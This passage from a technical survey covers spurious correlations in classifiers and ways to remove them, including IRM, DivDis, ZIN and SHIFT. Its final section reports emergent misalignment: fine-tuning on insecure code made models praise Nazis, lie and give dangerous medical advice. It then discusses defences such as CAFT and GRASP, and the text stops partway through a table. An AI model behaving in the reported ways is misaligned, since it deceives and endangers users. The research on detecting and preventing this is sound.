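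Veitch and colleagues' theory leaves the choice of Z to the analyst, as "a problem-specific judgement." Their model in which disease causes the image also assumes that sex itself doesn't affect disease risk, so it covers a difference in disease rates between the sexes that comes from how patients were selected, but not a biological one.

### Is every word a spurious cue?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a criterion that seems to avoid case-by-case judgement. They argued that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. The word *amazing* usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or used sarcastically. With two balanced classes, they therefore require P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

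Real datasets don't meet this requirement. Suppose the people who create the data discard a fraction r of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" label. The word then appears with the other label with probability 1/(2 − r), which is 52% for r = 0.08. Gardner and colleagues test for such deviations with

z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25/n),

where p is the observed share and n the number of times the word occurs. At 52%, z is only 0.4 for 100 occurrences but 4 for 10,000, so the test flags more and more words as a dataset grows. Gardner and colleagues accept that using *amazing* makes sense if the goal is to classify reviews accurately and not to test understanding. Their criterion therefore also depends on the purpose of the task.

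Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different words alike. If reviewers like pizza, both *pizza* and *amazing* predict a positive label in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing *pizza* with *movie* leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing *amazing* with *greasy* reverses it. A word can also matter without predicting the label by itself. If *isn't* and *delicious* are each equally common in positive and negative reviews, neither predicts the label alone, but changing either one reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness meaningfully requires knowledge of the domain. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) shows that the stricter view would also have to count some combinations of words as spurious, because a model that can exploit single words can exploit those combinations too.

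*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. In a film review, a director's name scores low on both. In MultiNLI, the word *not* is often necessary for a contradiction but isn't sufficient, so even a perfect classifier has to use it, although it is a standard example of a spurious cue.

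This distinction affects which repairs are safe. Joshi and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection to remove two cues from a network's representation of MultiNLI sentence pairs. One cue was "!!", which they had added to the data, and the other was the number of words the two sentences shared. Removing "!!" barely affected task accuracy, but removing word overlap lowered it considerably. When they instead trained networks on balanced data, "!!" became harder to recover from the representation, but word overlap did not. Finding a necessary feature in a repaired network is therefore not evidence that the repair failed.

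### Who judges in practice

To reject a feature, someone has to work out what it responds to and then decide whether the network may use it. Most published agreement rates cover only the first step.

For *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi had five crowdworkers judge each feature and counted it as spurious if most of them placed it outside the main object. Singla and colleagues later extended this to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious cases among 5,000 pairs of a class and a feature. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers judged the 3,840 new pairs, earning about $8 an hour. The workers were not asked whether the network should use the feature. A flame counts as spurious for "matchstick", for example, although Singla and colleagues note that it is useful evidence when its glare hides the match.

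Language models are good at predicting when a feature will activate. In *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 97.3% of such predictions. Judging whether a feature is relevant to a task is harder. *Less is Enough* (2026) reports that two annotators confirmed 84% to 86% of the features GPT-4o-mini had picked as relevant. They checked only those features, so the figure doesn't show how many relevant ones the model missed.

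*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) gives both kinds of error. Three psychologists and a language model judged the same 723 candidate features. After discussing their disagreements, the psychologists accepted 138, while the model accepted 286, and 103 were on both lists. The model therefore found 75% of the features the psychologists accepted, but only 36% of its own choices were among them. They gave the same verdict on 70% of all candidates. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

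κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ is about 0.31, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Karvonen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of SHIFT's human judge. They gave it the five texts that most activated a feature and the five words the feature most promoted, and it rated the feature's relation to concepts such as gender and nursing from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt where the model's ratings differed from theirs. Agreement then reached a κ of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. The model's errors tended to be missed connections, so the researchers treated any score of at least 1 as a match.

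The researchers also compared autoencoders' SHIFT scores before and after the model filtered the selected features, and found a correlation of 0.81. The filter therefore made fairly little difference to how the autoencoders compared, which is a reason to skip it when speed matters. But the correlation doesn't show that the model's judgement was sound, since a filter that let every feature through would give a correlation of 1. The model also didn't decide whether gender was a legitimate cue, because the researchers had chosen the concepts and the target beforehand.

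### How a verdict can go wrong

Judges usually see only a feature's strongest activations, but ablation changes the feature wherever it is active. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) argues that relying on the single strongest context makes interpretations less reliable. Singla and colleagues tested how far a feature's apparent meaning extends by showing workers images from the 260 that activated it most, about a fifth of the class. Most workers saw the same property throughout for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. So the labels were less reliable for the features someone would want to remove, and the test didn't cover the weaker activations in the other four-fifths of the class.

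A label can also be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether a feature responds to new texts that resemble those known to activate it. Eight features responded to none of the new texts despite interpretability scores above 0.9, although the way the texts were generated may explain three of them. If someone removed such a feature because it appeared to represent female pronouns, many female pronouns could still affect the classifier.

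Even when a feature is labeled correctly, people may disagree about whether it is spurious. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), a model that separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays relied on a concept named "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and monitoring leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut because the wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. A radiologist who wants an independent second opinion would agree, but someone sorting X-rays by urgency might want the model to use the wires. Similarly, a platform trying to catch as much abuse as possible may accept a cue that causes it to delete harmless posts by gay users, who have good reason to object.

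### Experts, affected people and automated judges

Experts can recognise which associations have a medical explanation, and people with different backgrounds notice different problems. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a panel of technical, medical and social experts who reviewed the visual features behind several medical classifiers. They found associations that technical or clinical reviewers working alone would probably have missed. Bell and Wang cite a proposal to let parties with different interests, including users, define the tests a model must pass. This would give people harmed by a cue a say in whether the model may use it, but someone would still have to choose the parties and settle their disagreements.

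Experts are also slow and can't judge features that are invisible to them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. A panel of experts might mistake such a feature for harmless texture and accept it, or reject a valid new sign of disease because it looks unfamiliar.

Automated judges can apply one rule to thousands of features, which makes them useful for screening if people check the results. In the final procedure of *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, a psychologist audits the model's labels and refers uncertain cases to a panel of three. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions with images, treats automatic flags only as candidates because a cue can be valid in one question and a shortcut in another. It then tests whether a model can answer without the image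 and whether removing the cue changes its answers. Finally, experts judge whether the edited question is still medically valid.

Automation can make a decision by the researchers look like a discovery about the network. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes AI agents that audit the features of a classifier for collapsed lung. Their prompt states that every patient with the condition in the training data had a chest drain, and it lists medical devices, image borders, text and positioning among the shortcuts to look for. Doctors and patients can at least read and dispute a written rule like this. But the list also includes other findings that "merely tend to co-occur" with the disease, and the agents have to judge those themselves from five X-rays.

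## What must be assumed for repair to work without disambiguating data?

To repair a classifier reliably without disambiguating data, one needs information from outside the training set. A comparison of two imaginary worlds shows why.

### Two worlds with the same training set

Two hypothetical worlds contain the same people and the same biographies. The label records a person's profession in one world and their gender in the other. In both worlds, the training set consists of male professors labeled 0 and female nurses labeled 1.

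| Biography | In the training set? | Label in the profession world | Label in the gender world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male professor | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Female nurse | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Female professor | No | 0 | 1 |
| Male nurse | No | 1 | 0 |

The training sets are identical, so a method that uses nothing else returns the same classifier in both worlds. For a female professor, that classifier answers either 0, which is right only in the profession world, or 1, which is right only in the gender world. The same goes for male nurses. On the biographies where gender and profession disagree, therefore,

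accuracy in the profession world + accuracy in the gender world = 1.

A method with random steps may return a different classifier on each run, but its chance of returning any particular classifier is the same in both worlds. Its expected accuracies in the two worlds therefore still add up to 100%, so they cannot both exceed 50%.

SHIFT's results show this trade-off. With retraining, SHIFT raised the Pythia classifier's profession accuracy on the balanced set by 31 points and lowered its gender accuracy by 35. Marks and colleagues chose which accuracy to raise when they judged each feature by its relevance to profession.

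Extra data can't change the sum of a method's accuracies in the two worlds if the data are the same in both. The accuracies would still add up to 1 if the method also used a pretrained network, general web text and a thousand unlabelled biographies of male nurses. To choose between the worlds, a method needs either information that differs between them, such as an instruction or a single label, or an assumption that one world is more likely. Some assumptions in the table provide neither. For example, separate features make a repair possible but don't show which feature to keep.

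| Assumption | What it buys | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A person knows the task | A choice between features without new examples | The person can't tell the features apart |
| The cue's reliability varies between known environments | A statistical test for the cue | The environments are too few or too similar |
| The network learns the cue first | A guess at which examples break the cue | The core feature is the easier one |
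| The network represents the core feature separately | Removal of the cue without loss of the core feature | The feature is missing or mixed with the cue |
| Pretraining favours the intended rule | A default choice | The pretraining data contain the same correlation |

### Knowing the task

The instruction "classify by profession" is enough to distinguish the two worlds, but someone has to turn it into a change to the classifier. Marks and colleagues did this by reading features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* applied the same knowledge directly to the text by deleting gendered words, with about the same result.

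Knowing the task doesn't help if the right and wrong features look alike. Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, describes a classifier that judges whether statements are true. On easy statements, "true" and "true according to smart humans" give the same answers, so the classifier could have learned either. Marks expects SHIFT to fail completely here, because a person reading the features would have as much trouble telling the two apart as a person reading the outputs. He is more hopeful about a system that guards a vault. One classifier might track what happens in the vault and another might track what the cameras show, and a feature for cameras should be easier to recognise.

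A person's choice also has no effect unless the network represents the two features separately. The ambiguous set can't provide that separation by itself. Linear erasure fails on that set because whatever predicts gender also predicts profession. SHIFT got its separate features from an autoencoder trained on other text, which led to a dispute about how much data the method uses.

### Did SHIFT use disambiguating data after all?

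Marks distinguishes two versions of the problem. In the hard version, researchers have no inputs for the task outside the ambiguous set. In the relaxed version, they also have unlabelled inputs on which the cue and the core feature disagree. He presents the biography experiment as a solution to a simple case of the hard version.

A commenter objected that the autoencoders learned their features from The Pile, a large collection of general text, and that the researchers interpreted the features there too. Because The Pile includes text about people who break the link between gender and profession, the commenter thought SHIFT was closer to the relaxed version.

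Marks replied that he expected to interpret the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. Some features activate only on female pronouns, and a reader would notice this in those biographies too. The reader couldn't rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but Marks called this "a bit of a crazy hypothesis". He accepted that similar alternatives might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour, but saw no fundamental reason to require disambiguating data.

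The reply is convincing for pronouns, which anyone can see in the text, but it doesn't address the commenter's other concern, about building the autoencoders. If every woman in the autoencoders' training text were a nurse, an autoencoder might have merged gender and nursing into one feature, making it impossible to remove gender alone. Marks and colleagues didn't train autoencoders on the ambiguous biographies alone, and Pythia itself had learned from general text, so their experiment didn't test whether SHIFT would work without outside text.

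In the two-worlds argument, general text is the same whether the label means gender or profession, so it could only help to separate the features. The researchers had to use their own judgement to choose which ones to keep. This makes SHIFT less demanding than a method that needs labelled exceptions, but it still depends on text in which the cue and the core feature don't always occur together.

The assumption about which cue is spurious can also come from pretraining, which may favor one rule over another. Some methods for language models assume that the spurious factor is the one that is unlikely under the pretrained model. This assumption is unreliable if the pretraining data contain the same spurious correlation, which may be why CLIP labelled most female doctors as nurses.

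### Using unlabelled inputs

In the relaxed version of the problem, the new inputs can reveal that several rules fit the training data. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use them to train several classifiers and choose between them afterwards. Their method, DivDis, gives one network several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled training set, but on the unlabelled inputs the heads have to give unrelated answers. The method minimises

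Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L is the usual loss on the training set. I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled inputs, which is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. R keeps a head from giving nearly every new input the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two added terms.

Lee and colleagues ask for heads whose answers are unrelated because disagreement alone isn't enough. A head that always gave the opposite answer to a background classifier would disagree with it on every new image while still using only the background. The mutual information between the two heads' answers would be as high as possible.

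In a test on Waterbirds without the 240 exceptions, DivDis trained two heads using the standard validation images as unlabelled inputs. It then used labels for the 16 images on which the heads disagreed most and kept the head that got more of them right. Worst-group accuracy was 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. Applying the same selection step to the ordinary pair gave only 36.0%, because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

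The 16 labels are disambiguating data, but they are needed only to choose between two finished classifiers. On the two-part images of digits and vehicles, one label was enough. Lee and colleagues also showed how to choose without any new labels, by displaying the part of a training image that each classifier relied on. One used the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could pick the right one. SHIFT also relies on a person's knowledge of the task.

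DivDis also assumes that the cue and the core feature are nearly unrelated in the unlabelled inputs, as they are in the balanced Waterbirds validation set. If bird and background instead agreed in 80% of the new images, with both kinds of bird and both backgrounds equally common, a perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier would share about 0.28 bits of information. The method would then penalise the pair of heads it is meant to find. DivDis did less well on the ordinary version of CelebA, with 55.0% worst-group accuracy.

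### Comparing several environments

Sometimes nobody knows which feature is the cue, but the data come from several known sources, such as hospitals or countries. Researchers call these environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes looking for a representation Φ on which one last layer w is the best choice in every environment at once:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e.

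Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ is the classifier that applies w to the representation. If grass accompanies cows more often in Ireland than in India, the best weight for grass differs between the two countries, so a representation that includes grass violates the condition. A representation that encodes only the animal can satisfy it.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give an example with two binary features. The core feature matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The cue matches it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Standard training produces a classifier that relies on the cue, because the cue is more reliable in both. In a new environment where the cue matches the label only 10% of the time, that classifier's accuracy falls to 10%. Invariant risk minimization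 produces a classifier that relies on the core feature, and its accuracy stays at 75%.

The exact condition is hard to optimise, so the usual version replaces it with a penalty that only tests whether multiplying all the scores by a constant would reduce the loss in any environment. A classifier that partly uses the cue can pass this test. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the cue 80% or 75%. When the cue reverses, the loss is 0.18 for the exact method, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the penalty version. All three still give the same yes-or-no answers, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy.

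In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in a linear model, invariant risk minimization recovers the right classifier only if there are more training environments than dimensions of spurious features. Otherwise, a classifier that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the right one. Three hospitals would be enough for two spurious dimensions, but an image network may encode hundreds. For nonlinear networks, they proved that a classifier can almost satisfy the penalised objective, behave almost perfectly on the training environments and still have nearly zero accuracy in a distant environment where the spurious correlations reverse.

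Environment labels also can't help with a fully ambiguous set. If gender matches profession in every hospital, a classifier based on gender satisfies the condition perfectly, and the two worlds remain identical. The labels can replace knowledge of which feature is the cue only if the cue's reliability varies between environments, so at least one environment must contain exceptions.

### Why one mixed dataset is not enough

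In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) asked what happens if the environments are merged without a record of which one each example came from. They constructed two settings with coloured digits, one where the digit's shape is the core feature and one where its colour is.

| How often the feature matches the label | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, in environments 1 and 2 | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
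| Colour, in environments 1 and 2 | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
| Shape, after merging | 75% | 75% |
| Colour, after merging | 85% | 85% |

The merged data are the same in both worlds. Both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. If the environments are kept separate, one can see which feature is stable.

This result goes beyond the biography argument because shape and colour indicate different labels in 32.5% of these examples, and even this many labelled exceptions don't show which feature is core. Exceptions do show this on Waterbirds, but only because the bird matches the label in every image and we assume that a core feature should. If the core feature can also have errors, this test no longer works. Lin and colleagues prove that, for any merged dataset from their model in which the spurious features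 matter, another process with different core features could have produced the same data.

Several methods are nevertheless meant to learn stable features from merged data. They usually assume that a network learns the cue first, so its mistakes identify the examples where the cue doesn't match the label. Just Train Twice relies on this assumption, as do two methods that Lin and colleagues tested, EIIL and learning from failures. EIIL uses a standard network's errors to infer environments, and learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a first network gets wrong. The table gives accuracy on new digits where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

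| Method | Knows the environments | Shape is the core feature | Colour is the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Standard training produces a classifier that relies mostly on colour in both worlds. EIIL treats whatever the initial network learned as the spurious cue, so it repairs the classifier in the first world and ruins it in the second. In a simulation with cues that changed over time, EIIL raised the lowest test accuracy from 7.6% to 59.4% in one setting and reduced it from 57.3% to 16.8% in another. Its assumption is therefore risky unless there is already reason to think that the spurious cue is easier to learn. For the biographies, it is doubtful that gender is easier to learn than profession, since Karvonen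 and colleagues' classifiers relied mainly on one or the other depending on the batch size.

### Replacing environment labels

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses additional information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. It searches for a way to split the data by this information that makes the spurious features look as unstable as possible, then trains a classifier that is stable across the split. Writing H for the remaining uncertainty about the label, the information has to meet two conditions:

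H(label | core features, split) = H(label | core features) for every split
H(label | cue, split) < H(label | cue) for at least one split.

The first condition is that the extra information adds nothing about the label once the core features are known. The second is that, for every cue, it reduces the uncertainty about the label that remains once the cue is known. Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient, and that the method fails if either is violated. The second condition can't be met in an ambiguous set, because H(label | cue) is already zero.

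Lin and colleagues tested ZIN on CelebA with smiling as the label and gender as the spurious cue. Given seven other annotations, such as age and glasses, but not gender, ZIN raised the lowest test accuracy from 47.6% to 67.3%. With only one annotation, accuracy did not improve. Invariant risk minimization reached 75.0% with gender labels. They also tested ZIN on satellite data, where the task was to identify the type of land cover in Africa after training on other regions. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the extra information and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition. Choosing suitable information therefore requires some knowledge of what causes what.

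### When the answer exists but is too hard to compute

Even if the environments determine the answer, finding it may take too long. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct such a case. The input is a long list of numbers. The label depends on these numbers only through a hidden combination of a few of them. One further number serves as the cue:

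cue = μₑ · label + noise,

where μₑ differs between environments. The hidden combination is the unique best answer according to a score that rewards predicting the label and penalises a relation to the label that varies between environments.

An exhaustive search can find this combination from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the time it needs grows exponentially. Zhou and colleagues prove that any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that came close to the combination would also solve another problem, which they assume has no fast solution. That problem also involves recovering a hidden combination of a few inputs. The assumption draws on the planted clique problem, which involves finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, but Zhou and colleagues don't claim that it follows from known results about planted cliques.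 The theorem concerns worst cases, and they list several conditions under which fast methods work.

In simulations with 20 features, four of them core, exhaustive search reached a given accuracy with up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. There are only 4,845 ways to choose four features from 20, but about 730 billion ways to choose four from the 2,048 in a ResNet-50's last representation.

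The difficulty in this construction is finding the core feature. The cue is easy to identify because it is a single number whose relation to the label changes. The theorem is therefore more informative about learning a core feature from scratch than about removing a cue from a network that already represents the core feature. A pretrained network may already have learned that feature, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

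For ordinary datasets, differences between environments may matter more than computation. In one of Zhou and colleagues' models, the number of examples needed scales with 1/γ², where γ measures how much the cue's behaviour varies between environments. Halving γ quadruples the data required, and at γ = 0 no amount of data is enough. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features found from 20% to 100%. They suggest measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments before attributing a failure to the algorithm.

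Their results on photographs support this advice less clearly. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for invariant risk minimization rose from 74% in the "low diversity" setting to 86% in the "high diversity" one. But the "high diversity" setting had no shared spurious correlation left, and standard training improved even more, from 68% to 84%.

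## Can unwanted features be kept out of language models and reward models during training?

Developers often fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on a small dataset for a particular purpose. The model can also pick up a trait of the dataset that is unrelated to that purpose. A dataset is called an ambiguous set if every example shows both the intended skill and the unwanted trait. Several methods try to keep the trait out by restricting what training can change inside the model. They have greatly reduced unwanted behaviour on standard tests, but they need either someone's judgement or an assumption about which internal direction carries the trait.

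### A persona learned from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning about the security flaws. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

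At least two rules fit the training data: write insecure code when asked for code, or act like a malicious person. They agree on every training example but not on a question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe a model's answers as a mixture over personas p:

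P(answer | question) = Σₚ P(answer | question, p) · P(p | question).

The model's persona normally depends on the question, so it answers a child's question as a teacher and a software question as an engineer. Every fine-tuning example here fits a malicious persona, so training makes that persona more likely for all questions. If its probability rises to 20% and it gives harmful answers half the time, about 10% of the answers to unrelated questions will be harmful.

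Betley and colleagues also ran a control that supports this account. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. The resulting model behaved normally on the standard questions. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that such models still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original data.

The educational framing did not entirely remove the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and then put the standard questions inside a similar classroom request. On average, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 had apparently learned to associate some of the bad behaviour with the training context.

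In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found features inside GPT-4o that fit the persona explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations. The feature that most strongly produced misaligned answers normally responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Subtracting this "toxic persona" direction from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misaligned answers.

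The same feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature's activation rose substantially once 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, the researchers had chosen the feature because it controlled a behaviour they already knew about, and they don't know whether the method would find a behaviour they hadn't foreseen.

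It is also unclear how general these signals are. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four openly available models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding a single feature. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures and finds that the behaviour depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

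### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to stop a model from learning such a persona. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, and record how its activations differ from the original model's on the same texts.
2. Find candidate directions in these differences, using either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder.
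3. Have a person or another language model read the texts that activate each direction most, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting the selected directions out of its activations at several layers.
5. Remove the projection when training is finished.

If the columns of Q are the selected directions, made perpendicular and of unit length, step 4 replaces each activation vector h with

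h − QQᵀh.

This is the projection used in linear erasure, applied to several directions at once. While it is in place, the model can't reduce the loss by writing more strongly along a selected direction just before the projection, so the gradient doesn't push it to do so. SHIFT leaves rejected features switched off permanently, whereas CAFT makes them available again after training, in the hope that the model hasn't learned to rely on them.

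In the insecure-code experiment, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. CAFT reduced this to 0.5% with principal components and 2.4% with sparse features. The aim is to learn the narrow task without the persona, so writing insecure code counts as the intended skill. On new coding tasks, the share of vulnerable answers fell from 93.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 84.8% with principal components and 87.3% with sparse features. The original model already wrote vulnerable code 39.9% of the time, so CAFT kept 83% of the increase from ordinary fine-tuning with principal components and 88% with sparse features.

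*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) summarises CAFT's best results as a roughly tenfold reduction in misalignment on two models. It also points out the drawback of having to train sparse autoencoders and interpret features for each new model.

Later tests were less favourable to CAFT. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on nine datasets that each combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one. One dataset gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French, and the aim was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming malicious. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods, although the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking. The tests used the researchers' own version of CAFT, which took the directions from a model trained to show only the unwanted trait.

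*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested CAFT on the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. CAFT reduced these biases modestly, but substantial bias remained in every model.

Most of the methods that Riché and colleagues compare with CAFT supply the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which developers drop after training. Preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations. An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights that already produces the trait. The researchers attach it while the model learns the task, then discard it. All three methods raise the probability that the model assigns to the bad examples, so training pushes its own weights less toward the trait.

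The effect of blocking features depends on which ones are blocked. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) tested this in ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. During fine-tuning, blocking sparse features related to data artefacts improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

### Finding the direction without labels

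CAFT needs someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find it from the weights alone with a method called GRASP. It applies to LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction ΔW. They treat this correction as proportional to the sum of the gradients from the N training examples, and assume that each gradient has the form

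gᵢ = αᵢuvᵀ + μ + ξᵢ.

The term αᵢuvᵀ teaches the unwanted trait, μ is the average gradient for the task, and ξᵢ is the variation between examples, whose root-mean-square size is at most τ. Three assumptions make it possible to pick out the trait:

1. **The trait is coherent.** The unit vectors u and v are the same for every example, and only the positive strength αᵢ varies. The vector v describes what the model reads from its activations and u what it writes back.
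2. **The task is complex.** The task gradient μ is spread roughly evenly over r separate directions, so no single direction accounts for more than ‖μ‖/√r. Insecure code, for example, includes database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in the program.
3. **The trait is surprising.** Its average strength ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and τ/√N. The researchers argue that a pretrained model can already write code but doesn't expect every answer to come from someone hiding an attack, so the persona produces larger gradients.

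Under these assumptions, the trait dominates the sum. The method takes the top singular vectors of ΔW, the pair of directions u₁ and v₁ along which the correction is strongest. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

|u₁·u| · |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − O(τ/(ᾱ√N)).

The left side is 1 when the method recovers both directions exactly. The last term shrinks as the dataset grows. Without that term, the bound is 1 − 2/(5 × 5) = 0.92 if the trait is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 directions. If the trait is only as strong as the task and the task has four directions, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

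The third assumption replaces the human judge by assuming, in effect, that whatever changes the model most coherently is unwanted. A novelist who fine-tuned a model on the same data to write a convincing villain would want to keep that change. If the task produced the largest change, GRASP would block the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover such cases, and suggest inspecting the directions before removing them.

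Once it has the directions, GRASP discards the first fine-tuned model and starts again. At every training step, it replaces the gradient g of each weight matrix with

g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

If u₁ and v₁ were both (1, 0), this would set the top-left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero and leave the other three entries unchanged. Training could then no longer change the top-left weight from its value in the original model. In practice, the optimiser rescales the gradients, so a little of the blocked change could still occur. The researchers measured this in 196 weight matrices of the medical model, where the share of the correction along the blocked direction fell from an average of 0.72 to 0.015.

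The table gives their results for insecure code. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The "labelled direction" comes from comparing activations on answers that a judge marked as aligned or misaligned.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
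| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

With the labelled direction, misalignment returned during the second epoch. The researchers attribute this to the model encoding the persona along new directions. With GRASP, misalignment did not return. The comparison with CAFT is less certain, because the CAFT figures appear to come from the original experiments and not from a rerun under the same conditions.

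The percentages also depend heavily on the decision to exclude incoherent answers. When the researchers included them, the rate for ordinary fine-tuning rose from 4.0% to 59.1%, while GRASP's stayed at zero. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that such rates vary with the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that models with similar rates can behave very differently.

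### Blocking new reliance instead of deleting the feature

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue for removing the correlation that the dataset introduced between trait and task, rather than the model's representation of the trait. That representation may be useful. For instance, representing how an attacker thinks may help a model explain a security flaw. GRASP preserves the pretrained model's existing use of the feature and only prevents fine-tuning from adding to it.

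The contrast with CAFT is smaller than this suggests, because CAFT restores the feature after training. During training, though, the model has to learn the task without any information carried by the blocked direction.

To test the argument, the researchers found directions without labels and compared three ways of using them: projecting them out of the activations during training, projecting them out of the finished model, and GRASP. They used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and two datasets, one of 7,049 conversations with subtly wrong medical advice and one of 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The political score in the table is the average lean of the model's text on unrelated political topics, from 0 for left to 1 for right. The two quality scores run from 0 to 5. The medical score measures how closely answers to medical questions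 follow the style of the training data.

| Method | Misaligned answers (medical) | Medical style | Political lean | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
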